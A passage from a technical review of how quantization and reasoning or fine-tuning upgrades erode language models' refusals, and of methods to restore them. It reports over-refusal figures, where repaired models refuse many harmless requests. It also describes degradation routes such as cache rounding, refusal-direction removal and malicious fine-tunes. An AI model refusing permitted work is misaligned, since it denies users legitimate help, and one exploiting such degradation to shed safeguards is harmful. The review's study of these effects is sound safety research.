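| Qwen2.5-7B | Q2_K | +2.4 | −12.3 |
| Mistral-7B | Q2_K | −2.1 | −11.4 |

Seven of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ builds are in this table. Refusal rates, as scored by a judge model, moved by no more than 2.7 points in the GGUF builds from 8 bits down to 5 and in the Q4_K_M builds. However, one of the six Q4_K_M builds failed the study's wider safety checks.

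Quality didn't even predict whether safety improved or worsened. Kadadekar compared 36 pairs of quality and safety measures. In every pair, higher quality went with better safety in some models and worse safety in others.

Rounding alone probably doesn't explain the largest drops in refusals. Llama-3.2-1B's quality score rose by more than 8 points in the two builds that lost most of their refusals. Rounding discards information, so it shouldn't improve a model that much. The baselines appear to come from the GGUF set, which ran in llama.cpp, whereas the AWQ and GPTQ builds ran in other software. If the programs formatted prompts differently, both quality and refusals could have changed.

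The size of the change also depends on how refusals are counted. The drops in the table seem to come from a search for refusal phrases, which differed from the judge by up to 65 points on a single build. By the judge's scores, no Q3_K_S build changed by more than 8.2 points, so the one in the table would not have qualified. But those scores also showed changes of more than 50 points among both the AWQ and the GPTQ builds, so the main finding doesn't depend on the phrase search.

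Kadadekar found no useful warning sign inside the models. The refusal direction barely moved in any AWQ or GPTQ build (cosine similarity above 0.97), even in those that had largely stopped refusing. The wording of refusals was more informative, because builds that lost more refusals also began their remaining ones in more varied ways. A screen based on these changes in wording flagged all ten builds in the table and cleared 23 of the other 35. However, Kadadekar fitted the screen to these same builds, and using it requires running harmful prompts through both the original and the quantized model.

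### Errors of the same size

A 4-bit build adds a particular pattern of small errors to the weights. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, November 2026) tested whether refusals respond to that pattern or to any errors of the same size in Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B. Kaya recorded the main tests and decision rules before collecting the data. One test supplied the start of a compliant reply and measured how often the model continued into harmful content. The other gave the model 400 jailbreak prompts and let it begin its own reply.

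The 8-bit builds served as a baseline for changes that don't matter. They predicted ordinary text almost exactly as well as the originals. Even so, in the prefilled test the judge's label changed on 9.6% of prompts for Qwen2.5-3B, 10.1% for Llama-3.2-3B and 3.0% for Qwen3-4B. These changes nearly cancelled out, so no overall rate moved by more than 1.2 percentage points.

*The Vulnerability Window* (2026) gives a simple account of such flips in models that judge which of two replies is better. If the model prefers one reply by a margin *m*, and rounding adds a random error with standard deviation σ, then

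$$P(\text{flip}) = \Phi\left(-\frac{|m|}{\sigma}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The chance of a flip is 16% when the margin equals σ and 2% when it is twice as large. The formula tends to predict too many flips, but it explains why they can be common when accuracy is stable. Rounding to 4 bits changed 6.37% of Qwen2.5-7B's judgements and moved its accuracy by only 0.07 points. Borderline refusals may flip in the same way. So may the labels in a safety test if the tester quantizes the judge, as Kaya did.

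Quantizing to 4 bits changed two of the three models by more than the baseline, in opposite directions. With a prefilled start, Qwen2.5-3B's rate of harmful replies rose from 18.0% to 24.2%. On the jailbreak prompts, Llama-3.2-3B's compliance rate fell by 10.3 points from 45.0%. The quantized Llama also refused 5.7 points more of the harmless requests written like jailbreaks, so it was not better at recognising harm. Qwen3-4B had looked 10 points more compliant on an earlier set of 200 jailbreak prompts, but the difference on 400 new ones was only 3.8 points and not significant.

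Kaya then used the real rounding error, *E*, to build altered versions of the two models that changed. Some versions used the same error values in shuffled positions, some used random noise of the same size, and others used *W* + *aE*, where *W* is the original weights and *a* scales the error. The table gives the shift in each model's rate of harmful or compliant replies, in percentage points.

| Error added to the weights | Qwen2.5-3B, prefilled start | Llama-3.2-3B, jailbreak prompts |
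|---|---|---|
| Real error | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Shuffled or random, average of six | +0.4 | −1.1 |
| Real error reversed (*a* = −1) | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Half the real error (*a* = ½) | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Twice the real error (*a* = 2) | +10.7 | −17.8 |

This is roughly what one would expect if the rate of compliance, *U*, changes smoothly with the weights. For small errors,

$$\Delta U \approx a\,(\nabla U \cdot E).$$

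The gradient ∇*U* is the direction in weight space that raises compliance fastest. An error raises compliance if it points partly along the gradient and lowers it if it points partly the opposite way, in proportion to the error's size. Random errors are equally likely to point either way, so their effects average out.

Individual errors had large effects that are obscured in the average. In Llama-3.2-3B, single shuffled or random errors shifted compliance by between −7.3 and +6.5 points, and the three shuffled ones averaged −4.8. The experiment shows that the direction of the shift depends on the particular error. It is weaker evidence that rounding errors differ as a class from shuffled or random ones, because six draws are few and a real rounding error could be another draw from the same wide distribution.

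### What doesn't predict the change

Kaya also tested other formats on the same two models. The loss column shows how much worse each build became at predicting the original model's harmless replies, in nats per token (the unit of the training loss).

| Build | Bits per weight | Loss, Qwen2.5-3B | Shift, Qwen2.5-3B | Loss, Llama-3.2-3B | Shift, Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 8.50 | 0.000 | +0.7 | 0.000 | −1.3 |
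| Q4_K_M | 5.00 | Not comparable | −1.2 | Not comparable | +2.5 |
| Round-to-nearest | 4.50 | 0.144 | +6.2 | 0.038 | −10.3 |
| AWQ | 4.50 | 0.080 | +4.8 | 0.032 | +1.0 |
| GPTQ | 4.50 | Build failed | None | 0.043 | −5.2 |
| MXFP4 | 4.25 | 0.265 | −0.7 | 0.069 | −16.0 |

MXFP4 damaged Qwen2.5-3B's predictions most but didn't change its rate of harmful replies. AWQ and round-to-nearest use the same number of bits, yet only round-to-nearest changed how often Llama-3.2-3B complied. Q4_K_M left Qwen2.5-3B's rate of harmful replies unchanged, but its extra bits don't explain this, because a round-to-nearest build that also used 5 bits raised the rate by 4.1 points. The Llama build with half the rounding error already complied 5.8 points less often, although its loss of 0.005 was probably too small for a quality check to detect.

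### The conflict over Llama-3.2-3B

The two studies seem to contradict each other on Llama-3.2-3B. Kadadekar's AWQ and GPTQ builds refused 21 to 23 points less often than the baseline. In Kaya's study, the AWQ build hardly changed, and the GPTQ and round-to-nearest builds became more cautious.

The builds have the same name but different weights, because different software and sample text produce different rounding errors. The matched-error experiment shows that the particular error can determine the direction of the change. The difference in software may also have affected Kadadekar's comparison directly. Kaya guarded against this by sending identical tokens to both programs, and they gave similar results at full precision.

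The studies also used different measures. Kadadekar counted refusals, while Kaya measured whether the reply did what the user wanted. A build that stops saying "I can't" but writes nothing useful would look less safe in Kadadekar's study and unchanged in Kaya's. The prompts differed too, and the same Llama build that complied less with jailbreaks showed no change when the start of its reply was prefilled. But prompts alone probably don't explain the conflict, since that build also complied 5 points less often on SORRY-Bench, which doesn't rely on jailbreaks.

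Q4_K_M changed little in either study. According to both, neither a good quality score nor the number of bits can show whether a build still refuses what the original model refused.

### No safest method

*Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2025), a larger audit, reached a similar conclusion. It tested 66 quantized variants, by Kaya's count, and found no method consistently safest. Its results for two models on 1,067 difficult questions show how the ranking changes. QUIK keeps the most important weights at higher precision, while QuIP# and AQLM round small groups of weights to entries in a shared table (vector quantization).

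| Method | Bits | Safe replies, Llama-3.1-8B | Safe replies, Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16 | 93.1% | 84.8% |
| QUIK | 4 | 93.3% | 76.4% |
| AWQ | 4 | 89.5% | 83.1% |
| QuIP# | 4 | 84.4% | 79.5% |
| AQLM | 2 | 89.0% | 77.9% |
| QuIP# | 2 | 84.3% | 70.1% |

QUIK was the safest 4-bit method for Llama and the least safe for Mistral. For Llama, AQLM at 2 bits was safer than QuIP# at 4 bits. The paper recommends vector quantization at 2 bits, but the only two methods it tested at that precision were both of this type.

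Human reviewers also checked some of the Llama builds. With QuIP# at 2 bits, the share of safe replies fell by 11.8 points. Only about half of that drop came from a rise in unsafe replies, and nearly all the rest came from gibberish or repetition. Multiple-choice safety questions were a poor substitute for reading replies, since the original Llama and a version with its refusal direction removed both averaged 73.9% on SafetyBench.

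Rounding sometimes has no measurable effect on the overall rate of harmful replies. In *Silent Alarm*, Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues (2026) gave the 313 StrongREJECT prompts to Gemma-2-9B and three ordinary Qwen3 models at 16, 8 and 4 bits, and no model's rate moved by more than 2 points. Their internal measure of willingness to comply rose in the Qwen3 models at 4 bits, which they interpret as a hidden weakness. Kaya's results give a reason to doubt that interpretation, because several builds shifted along the refusal direction without any change in behaviour.

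### Truthfulness at 4 and 2 bits

Quantization to 4 bits seems to affect truthfulness only slightly. In *Quantized but Deceptive?*, Fu, Long and colleagues (2025) asked models to label simple statements as true or false, such as statements about which country a city is in. The table shows the models' accuracy.

| Model | 16 bits | 4 bits (AWQ) | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.2% | 95.1% | 85.1% or 68.5%, depending on the method |
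| Llama-3.1-70B | 98.0% | 97.6% | 97.2% |
| Qwen2-72B | 99.0% | 98.2% | 98.5% |

There were exceptions at 4 bits. Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy on pairs of statements joined by "and" fell from 91.8% to 73.7% with AWQ but rose slightly with GPTQ.

On TruthfulQA, Llama-2-13B's share of truthful answers fell from 67.8% to about 64.5% when the model was quantized to 4 bits. Llama-3.1-8B's fell by less than 1 point, but its share of informative answers fell from 27.5% to about 23.5%. An answer of "I have no comment" counts as truthful but uninformative, so the quantized Llama-3.1-8B may have abstained slightly more often. Kadadekar also used TruthfulQA but reports no scores for individual builds, and the study's two judges agreed on only 73.8% of the TruthfulQA answers.

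Factual answers from documents also held up fairly well in Kharinaev and colleagues' audit. The share of responses containing the correct answer fell by 3 percentage points or less in five of the six 4-bit builds. In the sixth, Mistral quantized with QUIK, it fell from 71.8% to 51.9%.

Fu and colleagues emphasise that quantized models gave false answers when a prompt told them to lie, although their activations still separated true statements from false ones. A model that lies on request is following an instruction, so this result doesn't show that quantization made the models less honest. None of these tests directly measures how often a model admits that it doesn't know.

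### Repair during quantization

Developers can restore refusals during or soon after quantization. In *Q-resafe*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave the same prompts to the original and quantized models, then trained the quantized model to prefer the original's replies. To save computation, they updated only the weights that mattered most to the model's predictions on the training prompts. They scored each weight by the absolute value of its product with the gradient of the loss.

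The repair was tested on versions of Llama-2-7B-Chat made with LLM-QAT and QLoRA, which combine 4-bit quantization with training. Before the repair, the LLM-QAT version complied with 16.9% of harmful requests and the QLoRA version with 42.3%, compared with 0.3% for the original model. Some of that increase probably comes from training on ordinary chat data rather than from rounding.

| Repair | Unsafe rate, LLM-QAT | GPU hours | Unsafe rate, QLoRA | GPU hours |
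|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 12.4% | 8.4 | 26.9% | 3.4 |
| Preference training (DPO) | 1.5% | 9.6 | 2.4% | 3.8 |
| Q-resafe | 1.6% | 1.2 | 2.4% | 1.2 |

Ordinary preference training worked just as well, so selecting which weights to update saved time but didn't improve safety further. The selection was also broad. In a separate test, updating the top 60% of weights brought the unsafe rate to 1.8%, whereas updating the top 20% left it at 13.9%.

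Chen and colleagues repaired AWQ-quantized models without further training by keeping the safety-critical weights at 16 bits. The paper compares a rate of 0.3% before quantization with 42.4% after, but the second figure comes from a test with altered sampling settings. Under those settings, the original model's rates were already 18% to 30%, and 4-bit AWQ raised them by 5 to 17 points. The repair brought them back to within about 1 point of the original model's rates. If it kept 60% of the weights at 16 bits, however, the model would average 11.2 bits per weight and lose most of the memory saving.

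The 8-bit AWQ builds were nearly as unsafe as the 4-bit ones, although 8-bit rounding errors are far smaller. This conflicts with Kadadekar's and Kaya's 8-bit results and suggests that something besides rounding differed between the original and quantized builds.

Quantization can also be a convenient time to restore refusals that a model lost through fine-tuning. *Q-realign* (2026) adjusts the quantization settings of each layer so that activations for harmful and harmless requests separate again. The method took 40 minutes for a 7-billion-parameter model on one consumer graphics card, and it needs no further fine-tuning.

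### Larger models and serving formats

The refusal results above come from models of at most 9 billion parameters. Some evidence on larger models comes from KV cache quantization, a related technique that companies use to serve models. While a model writes, it stores intermediate results for every earlier token, called keys and values, to avoid recomputing them. This cache grows with the context, and storing it at lower precision saves memory without changing the weights.

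In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026) quantized the KV caches of 11 models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters and measured the share of each original model's refusals that turned into compliance. At 4 bits, Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals, although its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by only 3%. At 3 bits, Llama-3.1 predicted text much worse but lost only 1.7% of its refusals. Gemma-2-9B lost 0.8% at 3 bits and 91.8% at 2 bits.

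The largest drops in refusals may not mean that the models give more harmful help. Qwen2.5-7B lost 90.3% of its refusals at 4 bits, but its perplexity had already risen about 1,800-fold at 6 bits. A model with that much damage probably writes nonsense, which a judge could count as compliance because it isn't a refusal.

Xu and colleagues trace some of the losses to single large values that make the rounding steps coarser for their whole group, as in the rounding example. If the values that matter for refusal are small and share a scale with very large ones, rounding can erase them. In that case, giving each channel (one position in the key or value list) its own scale restores many refusals. This doesn't help if the values that matter are the large ones, or if the damage is spread over many layers.

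Their test closest to commercial practice used vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, with the cache in FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format. Qwen2.5-7B lost 30.3% of its refusals with one version of FP8 and 7.1% with another, compared with 0.2% with evenly spaced 8-bit levels. The worse version uses more of its bits to cover a wide range of values, which leaves only four levels between each power of two and the next. These figures count only lost refusals, and new refusals elsewhere might offset some of them. Even so, they show that an 8-bit cache isn't necessarily safe.

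Larger models seem to tolerate lower precision better. With a 4-bit cache, Mistral-Small-24B kept the refusals that Mistral-7B lost, but Qwen2.5-72B still lost 98.4% of its refusals with a 2-bit cache. The true-or-false tests follow the same pattern, since 2-bit rounding lowered the 70-billion-parameter Llama's score by less than 1 point and the 8-billion-parameter Llama's by at least 12. The drops of 20 to 68 points in small models quantized with AWQ and GPTQ are therefore a poor estimate for a leading commercial model. The unpredictability is more likely to apply to such a model, because it appeared across model families, methods and precisions, and in cache tests on models with up to 72 billion parameters.

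## Restoring safety after an upgrade, and what it costs

Developers can repair a model's refusals after an upgrade, protect them during the upgrade's training, or strengthen them beforehand. Each approach can reduce the ability that the upgrade added, and can also make the model refuse harmless requests.

### The safety tax

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured what models lose when their safety is restored after reasoning training. They gave three 32-billion-parameter reasoning models, all built on the same Qwen chat model, five passes of SFT on 1,000 safety examples. They tested two sets of examples, DirectRefusal and SafeChain. DirectRefusal pairs every harmful question with the same short reasoning trace and a flat refusal. SafeChain uses long reasoning traces generated by a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model.

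The table shows results for s1.1-32B. The unsafe rate comes from 1,000 BeaverTails questions, and the accuracy scores come from competition mathematics (AIME 2024 and MATH-500) and graduate-level science (GPQA).

| Stage | Unsafe rate | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH-500 | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model | 16.7% | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 40.8% |
| After reasoning training | 60.4% | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 63.4% |
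| Then DirectRefusal | 0.8% | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 32.5% |
| Then SafeChain | 30.8% | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 56.3% |

DirectRefusal removed nearly all the harmful answers but left the model less accurate than the chat model had been before the upgrade. SafeChain kept about two-thirds of the upgrade's accuracy gain, but the model still gave harmful answers almost twice as often as the original chat model.

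Huang and colleagues call the lost accuracy a safety tax and conclude that it seems unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training. They tested only two datasets and one training recipe, which is thin evidence for that conclusion. A model could also lose accuracy without becoming safer. LIMO-32B, another of the three models, lost 8 points on GPQA after SafeChain training, and its unsafe rate rose from 29.5% to 30.5%. The third model was a distilled version of R1, so SafeChain's traces probably resembled its own. That model lost only 1 point on GPQA, and its unsafe rate fell from 50.7% to 42.1%.

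### Safety data in the model's own words

Xie, Huang and colleagues attribute the safety tax to a mismatch between the safety data and the model's own style. Their February 2026 reply, *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, shares an author with the original study. The team had s1.1-7B reword each safety trace and answer before training on them. When a reworded version exceeded 5,000 tokens or commented on the task, they used the original text instead.

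Before any repair, the model averaged 57.8% on four reasoning tests and gave harmful answers to 55.1% of BeaverTails questions. The table shows the results after training on the original and reworded versions of three datasets.

| Safety data | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, reworded | Unsafe rate, original | Unsafe rate, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 48.7% | 1.2% | 1.9% |
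| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% | 17.1% | 4.8% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% | 40.0% | 39.9% |

Xie and colleagues also show that accuracy fell as the model's answers to mathematics problems drifted further from its earlier ones. This correlation is weak evidence that the drift lowered accuracy, because a model that starts getting problems wrong will also write different answers. A better test kept the number of training examples at 600 and raised the share of them that were reworded from 0 to 100%, which increased accuracy from 29.0% to 66.4%.

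Style mismatch may be only part of the explanation. Rewording helped most with DirectRefusal and R1-ACT, whose traces follow a fixed pattern, and added only 3.4 points with STAR-1, whose traces are more varied. Training on a repeated pattern may itself lead a model to cut its reasoning short, and rewording would break up that pattern.

The strength of the training probably matters too. With QLoRA and a lower learning rate, training on the reworded DirectRefusal data raised the share of safe replies on three other tests from 38.3% to 98.7%, and reasoning accuracy rose slightly, to 59.2%. The original data had almost no effect under the same settings. So the safety tax is avoidable in at least one case, although only models trained on the original data were tested for over-refusal.

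### Ten examples

Xie and colleagues then repeated the repair with only ten examples from each original dataset. Over-refusal here is the share of requests the model refuses in XSTest, a set of questions that sound dangerous but are harmless.

| Safety data | Examples | Safe replies, three tests | Unsafe rate, BeaverTails | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 38.3% | 55.1% | 0% |
| DirectRefusal | 1,000 | 99.5% | 1.2% | 50.2% |
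| DirectRefusal | 10 | 89.3% | 5.7% | 48.2% |
| STAR-1 | 1,000 | 98.4% | 17.1% | 50.8% |
| STAR-1 | 10 | 98.2% | 3.1% | 69.8% |
| R1-ACT | 959 | 98.4% | 40.0% | 18.8% |
| R1-ACT | 10 | 88.4% | 28.8% | 56.2% |

Ten examples can't teach a model what is dangerous about drugs, weapons and fraud, so it must have learned that earlier. Yong and Bach's repair with 50 examples is most naturally read the same way. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence from two Qwen2.5 models. After reasoning training, a probe could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones with 98% accuracy. A second probe, used to predict whether the model would refuse, did no better than always guessing the more common outcome.

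But the model could have kept its knowledge of harm and still lost its old refusals. The ten examples may have taught it a new, cruder rule, such as refusing anything that sounds alarming. The high over-refusal rates suggest this.

In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) mixed refusal examples into later training. In the original Llama-3-8B, removing the refusal direction eliminated 69% of refusals. In the model trained on refusal examples, removing that model's own refusal direction eliminated only 6%, so its refusals seem to have worked differently. The experiment used 500 safety examples during training, so the result may not carry over to adding ten afterwards.

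Most likely, the upgrade weakened the link between recognising harm and refusing, and a few examples can build a new one. Giving the same ten examples to a base model with no safety training would test this. If that model learned to refuse just as quickly, the speed of the repair would not show whether the old refusals had survived.

### Repair by random changes to the weights

In November 2026, Latif and colleagues repaired VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model built on Qwen2.5-3B, with evolution strategies. This method doesn't compute gradients. At each step it makes 30 copies of the model, adds random noise to each copy's weights, and scores the copies' replies. It then moves the weights towards the noise that scored well:

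$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,\big[\,g + \lambda\,(\theta_0 - \theta)\,\big]$$

Here Δθ is the change in the weights θ, *g* is the average of the noise, weighted by score, and α is the step size. The second term, with strength λ, pulls the model back towards its starting weights θ<sub>0</sub> to protect its other abilities.

The training set had 15 harmful and 15 harmless prompts. The score rewarded safe reasoning traces and answers on the harmful prompts, and helpful answers on the harmless ones. A safety system prompt helped the model produce some good replies to learn from, and the researchers removed it for the test.

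| Version | Unsafe rate | Mathematics (MATH-200) |
|---|---|---|
| VibeThinker-3B | 15.4% | 93.0% |
| Evolution strategies with the pull | 9.9% | 92.5% |
| Evolution strategies without the pull | 13.8% | 91.5% |
| GRPO | 15.2% | 88.0% |

The repair lowered VibeThinker's unsafe rate to about that of Qwen2.5-3B (10.5%), and the model solved one fewer of 200 mathematics problems. The 95% interval for the drop in the unsafe rate is 3.5 to 7.6 percentage points. It accounts only for the choice of test prompts, not for variation between training runs, because each method had a single training seed. The same Claude model was the judge in both training and testing, so VibeThinker may partly have learned that judge's preferences. Latif and colleagues had also used the test prompts in earlier exploratory runs, and they didn't measure over-refusal.

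Evolution strategies needed fewer prompts than GRPO (30 compared with 1,000) but more training replies (90,000 compared with 19,200), so the two methods can't be compared cleanly.

*SafeSteer* (Li, An and colleagues, 2026) limits the damage in another way, by training the model to copy a teacher's probabilities for only 50 tokens typical of refusals. The teacher is the same model with the refusal direction added to its activations. Training on 100 harmful prompts cut Qwen2.5-7B's average unsafe rate from 4.6% to 1.5% and left its general ability unchanged, but Llama-3-8B's rate fell only from 3.8% to 3.5%. Both were ordinary chat models, so the method is untested on models that have been through an upgrade. The teacher also refuses harmless requests, and the training included no harmless prompts to counter that.

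### Protecting refusals during training

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on three tasks in a row: code, German summaries and science questions. At each stage, they mixed 500 safety prompts, 70% harmful and 30% harmless, into 5,000 task examples. They trained one version on written refusals and helpful answers, and another to match the original model's raw scores for each possible next token on the same prompts.

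The written answers cut Mistral's unsafe rate to 1.0%, compared with 69.6% after task training alone, but they also made it refuse 66.4% of a difficult set of harmless requests, up from 13.0% in the original model. Matching the original model's scores gave an unsafe rate of 46.7% and an over-refusal rate of 18.1%. The unsafe rate stayed high because this method preserved the original model's behaviour, and the original Mistral already had an unsafe rate of 52.1%.

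Matching therefore suits a model that was already safe. Llama's unsafe rate was 5.8% originally, 38.3% after task training alone and 4.9% with matching. On XSTest, matching left Llama's over-refusal at 4.5%, while the written answers raised it to 24.9%. Task scores were similar in every version.

The balance of harmful and harmless prompts in the safety data also matters. When Mistral trained with both methods at once, an equal mix lowered over-refusal by 11 to 15 points but raised the unsafe rate by 1 to 6 points. *DataRx* (2026) found a similar trade-off when it mixed safety data into training on school mathematics.

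Zhu and colleagues use no safety examples during training. They find a direction *S* that separates refusing from complying, then penalise the model for moving along it:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \gamma\,\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{\ell \in M}\big((h_\ell - h_\ell^{\text{orig}})\cdot S_\ell\big)^2$$

Here *h* is the activation at layer ℓ, *M* is the set of protected layers, and γ is the strength of the penalty. Reasoning training without the penalty raised the unsafe rate from 10.0% to 20.3% in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and from 13.3% to 25.3% in a 7-billion-parameter one. With the penalty, the rate was 10.0% in the smaller model and 11.3% in the larger one. Protecting seven layers of the smaller model wasn't enough because the shift continued in later layers. The researchers therefore extended the penalty to 14 layers.

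The penalty lowered the two models' GPQA scores by 2.7 and 4.4 points, leaving both below their original scores. In the larger model, the penalty improved safety partly by making long reasoning traces less common, which undid some of the upgrade.

### Two teachers

*On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety* (Guo, Ma and colleagues, 2026) combines a teacher for safety with a teacher for the task. Its July experiment repaired models after a malicious fine-tune, but the training protects safety and the new skill at the same time, which a method used during an upgrade must also do.

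They first trained three chat models to write database queries in SQL, with 1,500 harmful examples mixed in. The student started as a copy of the corrupted model. The original chat model became the safety teacher, and a frozen copy of the corrupted model became the task teacher. The type of example decides which teacher's probabilities *q* the student should match:

$$q_t = \begin{cases} \pi_{\text{safe}}(\cdot \mid x_{<t}) & \text{for a harmful prompt} \\ \pi_{\text{task}}(\cdot \mid x_{<t}) & \text{for a task example} \end{cases}$$

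The student matches the teacher's most likely tokens individually and treats the rest as a single group. Despite the paper's title, its algorithm has no step where the student generates its own text.

| Model | Unsafe rate, original | Corrupted | Repaired | SQL accuracy, corrupted | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 1.7% | 62.1% | 2.4% | 61.1% | 62.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.3% | 61.6% | 7.9% | 69.6% | 69.6% |
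| Gemma-2-9B | 2.4% | 63.3% | 5.3% | 69.3% | 68.9% |

Removing the task teacher in a separate Llama test lowered SQL accuracy from 60.7% to 56.3% and hardly changed the unsafe rate.

The prompt format matters here, as it did in ordinary distillation. These repairs used the chat format. Repairing Llama in a plain format instead left an unsafe rate of 26.0% in the chat format, even with the most training data. When Guo and colleagues tested the chat-repaired Llama in the plain format, it fulfilled 19.7% of harmful requests. The original Llama fulfilled 18.6% in that format, so the repair had restored the original model's behaviour, including its weakness there. Guo and colleagues instead treat the 19.7% rate as a limit of the repair.

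### Safety before the upgrade

Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Mid-Training*, add a safety training stage between pretraining and chat training. For each of about 185,000 prompts, 23% of them unsafe, the base model writes a short document covering the goal, relevant facts, possible consequences and best response. It then writes a reasoning trace and an answer. A larger Qwen model filters the results, and the base model trains on the remaining text, about 200 million tokens.

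They then ran supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on about 10,000 general examples with no safety data, to see how much safety would remain. The table gives average unsafe rates.

| Qwen3 size (parameters) | Base model | After mid-training | After mid-training and general SFT | After general SFT only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 30.4% | 8.4% | 11.2% | 26.3% |
| 4 billion | 34.1% | 6.6% | 7.6% | 13.6% |
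| 8 billion | 25.4% | 4.9% | 5.1% | 11.6% |

The mid-trained models kept most of their safety and also scored higher on general ability. The result was similar with GRPO, where leaving safety data out of training made the final 4-billion-parameter model 1.4 points less safe if it had been mid-trained and 13.2 points less safe if it hadn't.

This SFT probably weakened safety less than a typical upgrade would, because each model trained on traces it had written itself, in a format that considers consequences. The mid-trained 4-billion-parameter model's unsafe rate, averaged over three SFT mixtures, was 5.9% with its own traces and 9.4% with traces from Claude Sonnet 4.6. The comparison models had no conventional safety training before the general SFT, so the experiment doesn't show that mid-training protects refusals better than such training does.

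Mid-training can also cause over-refusal. When Zhao and colleagues used only unsafe prompts, the rate of unsafe responses fell to zero, but the model refused many more harmless requests. They found the best balance when about a quarter of the prompts were unsafe.

### The costs side by side

Each cell compares a model without the protection to one with it. The tests and judges differ from row to row, so the rows can't be ranked.

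| Time | Method and model | Unsafe rate | Over-refusal | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After | DirectRefusal, s1.1-32B | 60.4% → 0.8% | Not reported | Reasoning, 63.4% → 32.5% |
| After | SafeChain, s1.1-32B | 60.4% → 30.8% | Not reported | Reasoning, 63.4% → 56.3% |
| After | DirectRefusal, s1.1-7B | 55.1% → 1.2% | 0% → 50.2% | Reasoning, 57.8% → 18.5% |
| After | Reworded DirectRefusal, s1.1-7B | 55.1% → 1.9% | Not reported | Reasoning, 57.8% → 48.7% |
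| After | Evolution strategies, VibeThinker-3B | 15.4% → 9.9% | Not reported | Mathematics, 93.0% → 92.5% |
| After | SafeSteer, Qwen2.5-7B (not upgraded) | 4.6% → 1.5% | Not reported | General, 68.9% → 69.2% |
| After (malicious training) | Two teachers, Llama-2-7B | 62.1% → 2.4% | Not reported | SQL, 61.1% → 62.6% |
| During | Written safety answers, Mistral-7B | 69.6% → 1.0% | 3.9% → 66.4% | Code, 54.1 → 53.2 |
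| During | Matching the original, Mistral-7B | 69.6% → 46.7% | 3.9% → 18.1% | Code, 54.1 → 53.9 |
| During | Matching the original, Llama-3-8B | 38.3% → 4.9% | 11.1% → 74.9% | Code, 52.8 → 53.9 |
| During | Direction penalty, Qwen2.5-7B | 25.3% → 11.3% | Not reported | Science, 35.7% → 31.3% |
| Before | Mid-training, Qwen3-4B (after general SFT) | 13.6% → 7.6% | Rises sharply with only unsafe prompts | General, 59.4% → 74.9% |

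Llama's 74.9% refusal rate on the difficult set is only slightly higher than the original model's 72.4%. The number of missing entries is a larger problem. Safety training also caused heavy over-refusal in reasoning models given long inputs, so a low unsafe rate and a good mathematics score aren't enough to conclude that a repair has few side effects.

The choice of method also depends on which models a developer has and can train. Only developers who train the base model can use mid-training. A developer upgrading a finished chat model can keep the original as a teacher, as Q-resafe does after quantization, provided the original refused well. Someone who downloads an upgraded model without the original has to repair it. For that, the evidence favours gentle training on safety answers in the model's own words, with harmless requests included.

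None of these experiments tested whether abstention recovers along with refusal. The best-supported remedy for lost abstention is still to make 10% of the reinforcement learning problems unanswerable, which a developer has to do during the upgrade.

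## Testing again after each stage

A repair helps only if someone checks that it worked on the version people will use. Most experiments measure the effect of a single change, but commercial models go through several, and developers rarely release the checkpoints in between.

### Twelve checkpoints of Olmo 3

Latif and colleagues could track refusals across training stages because the Olmo 3 checkpoints are public. They tested 12 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter model. Two branches start from the same base model and go through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. The Instruct branch learns to answer directly, and the Think branch learns to write a reasoning trace first. Five more checkpoints, called RL-Zero, come from applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model.

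Each checkpoint answered 436 prompts from SORRY-Bench and 1,200 from AILuminate, a safety test from the industry group MLCommons. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged the final answers. The last column uses SORRY-Bench's own judge, which counts many more replies as fulfilling the request.

| Checkpoint | Unsafe rate, SORRY-Bench | Unsafe rate, AILuminate | SORRY-Bench, own judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.0% | 35.4% | 55.4% |
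| Instruct, SFT | 3.0% | 4.8% | 14.2% |
| Instruct, DPO | 5.3% | 8.9% | 24.9% |
| Instruct, final | 3.9% | 9.8% | 24.1% |
| Think, SFT | 8.9% | 13.8% | 34.9% |
| Think, DPO | 12.2% | 18.2% | 46.3% |
| Think, final | 7.6% | 15.3% | 34.6% |
| RL-Zero, instruction following | 10.3% | 13.9% | 18.1% |
| RL-Zero, mixture | 20.2% | 25.8% | 37.2% |
| RL-Zero, code | 25.7% | 32.8% | 47.3% |
| RL-Zero, mathematics | 35.1% | 39.2% | 44.1% |
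| RL-Zero, general | 55.7% | 59.3% | 89.0% |

Nearly all of the refusal behavior came from supervised fine-tuning (SFT). *How I Aligned Your Model* reports the same pattern in other model families, where the base models almost never refused but the instruction-tuned versions reliably did.

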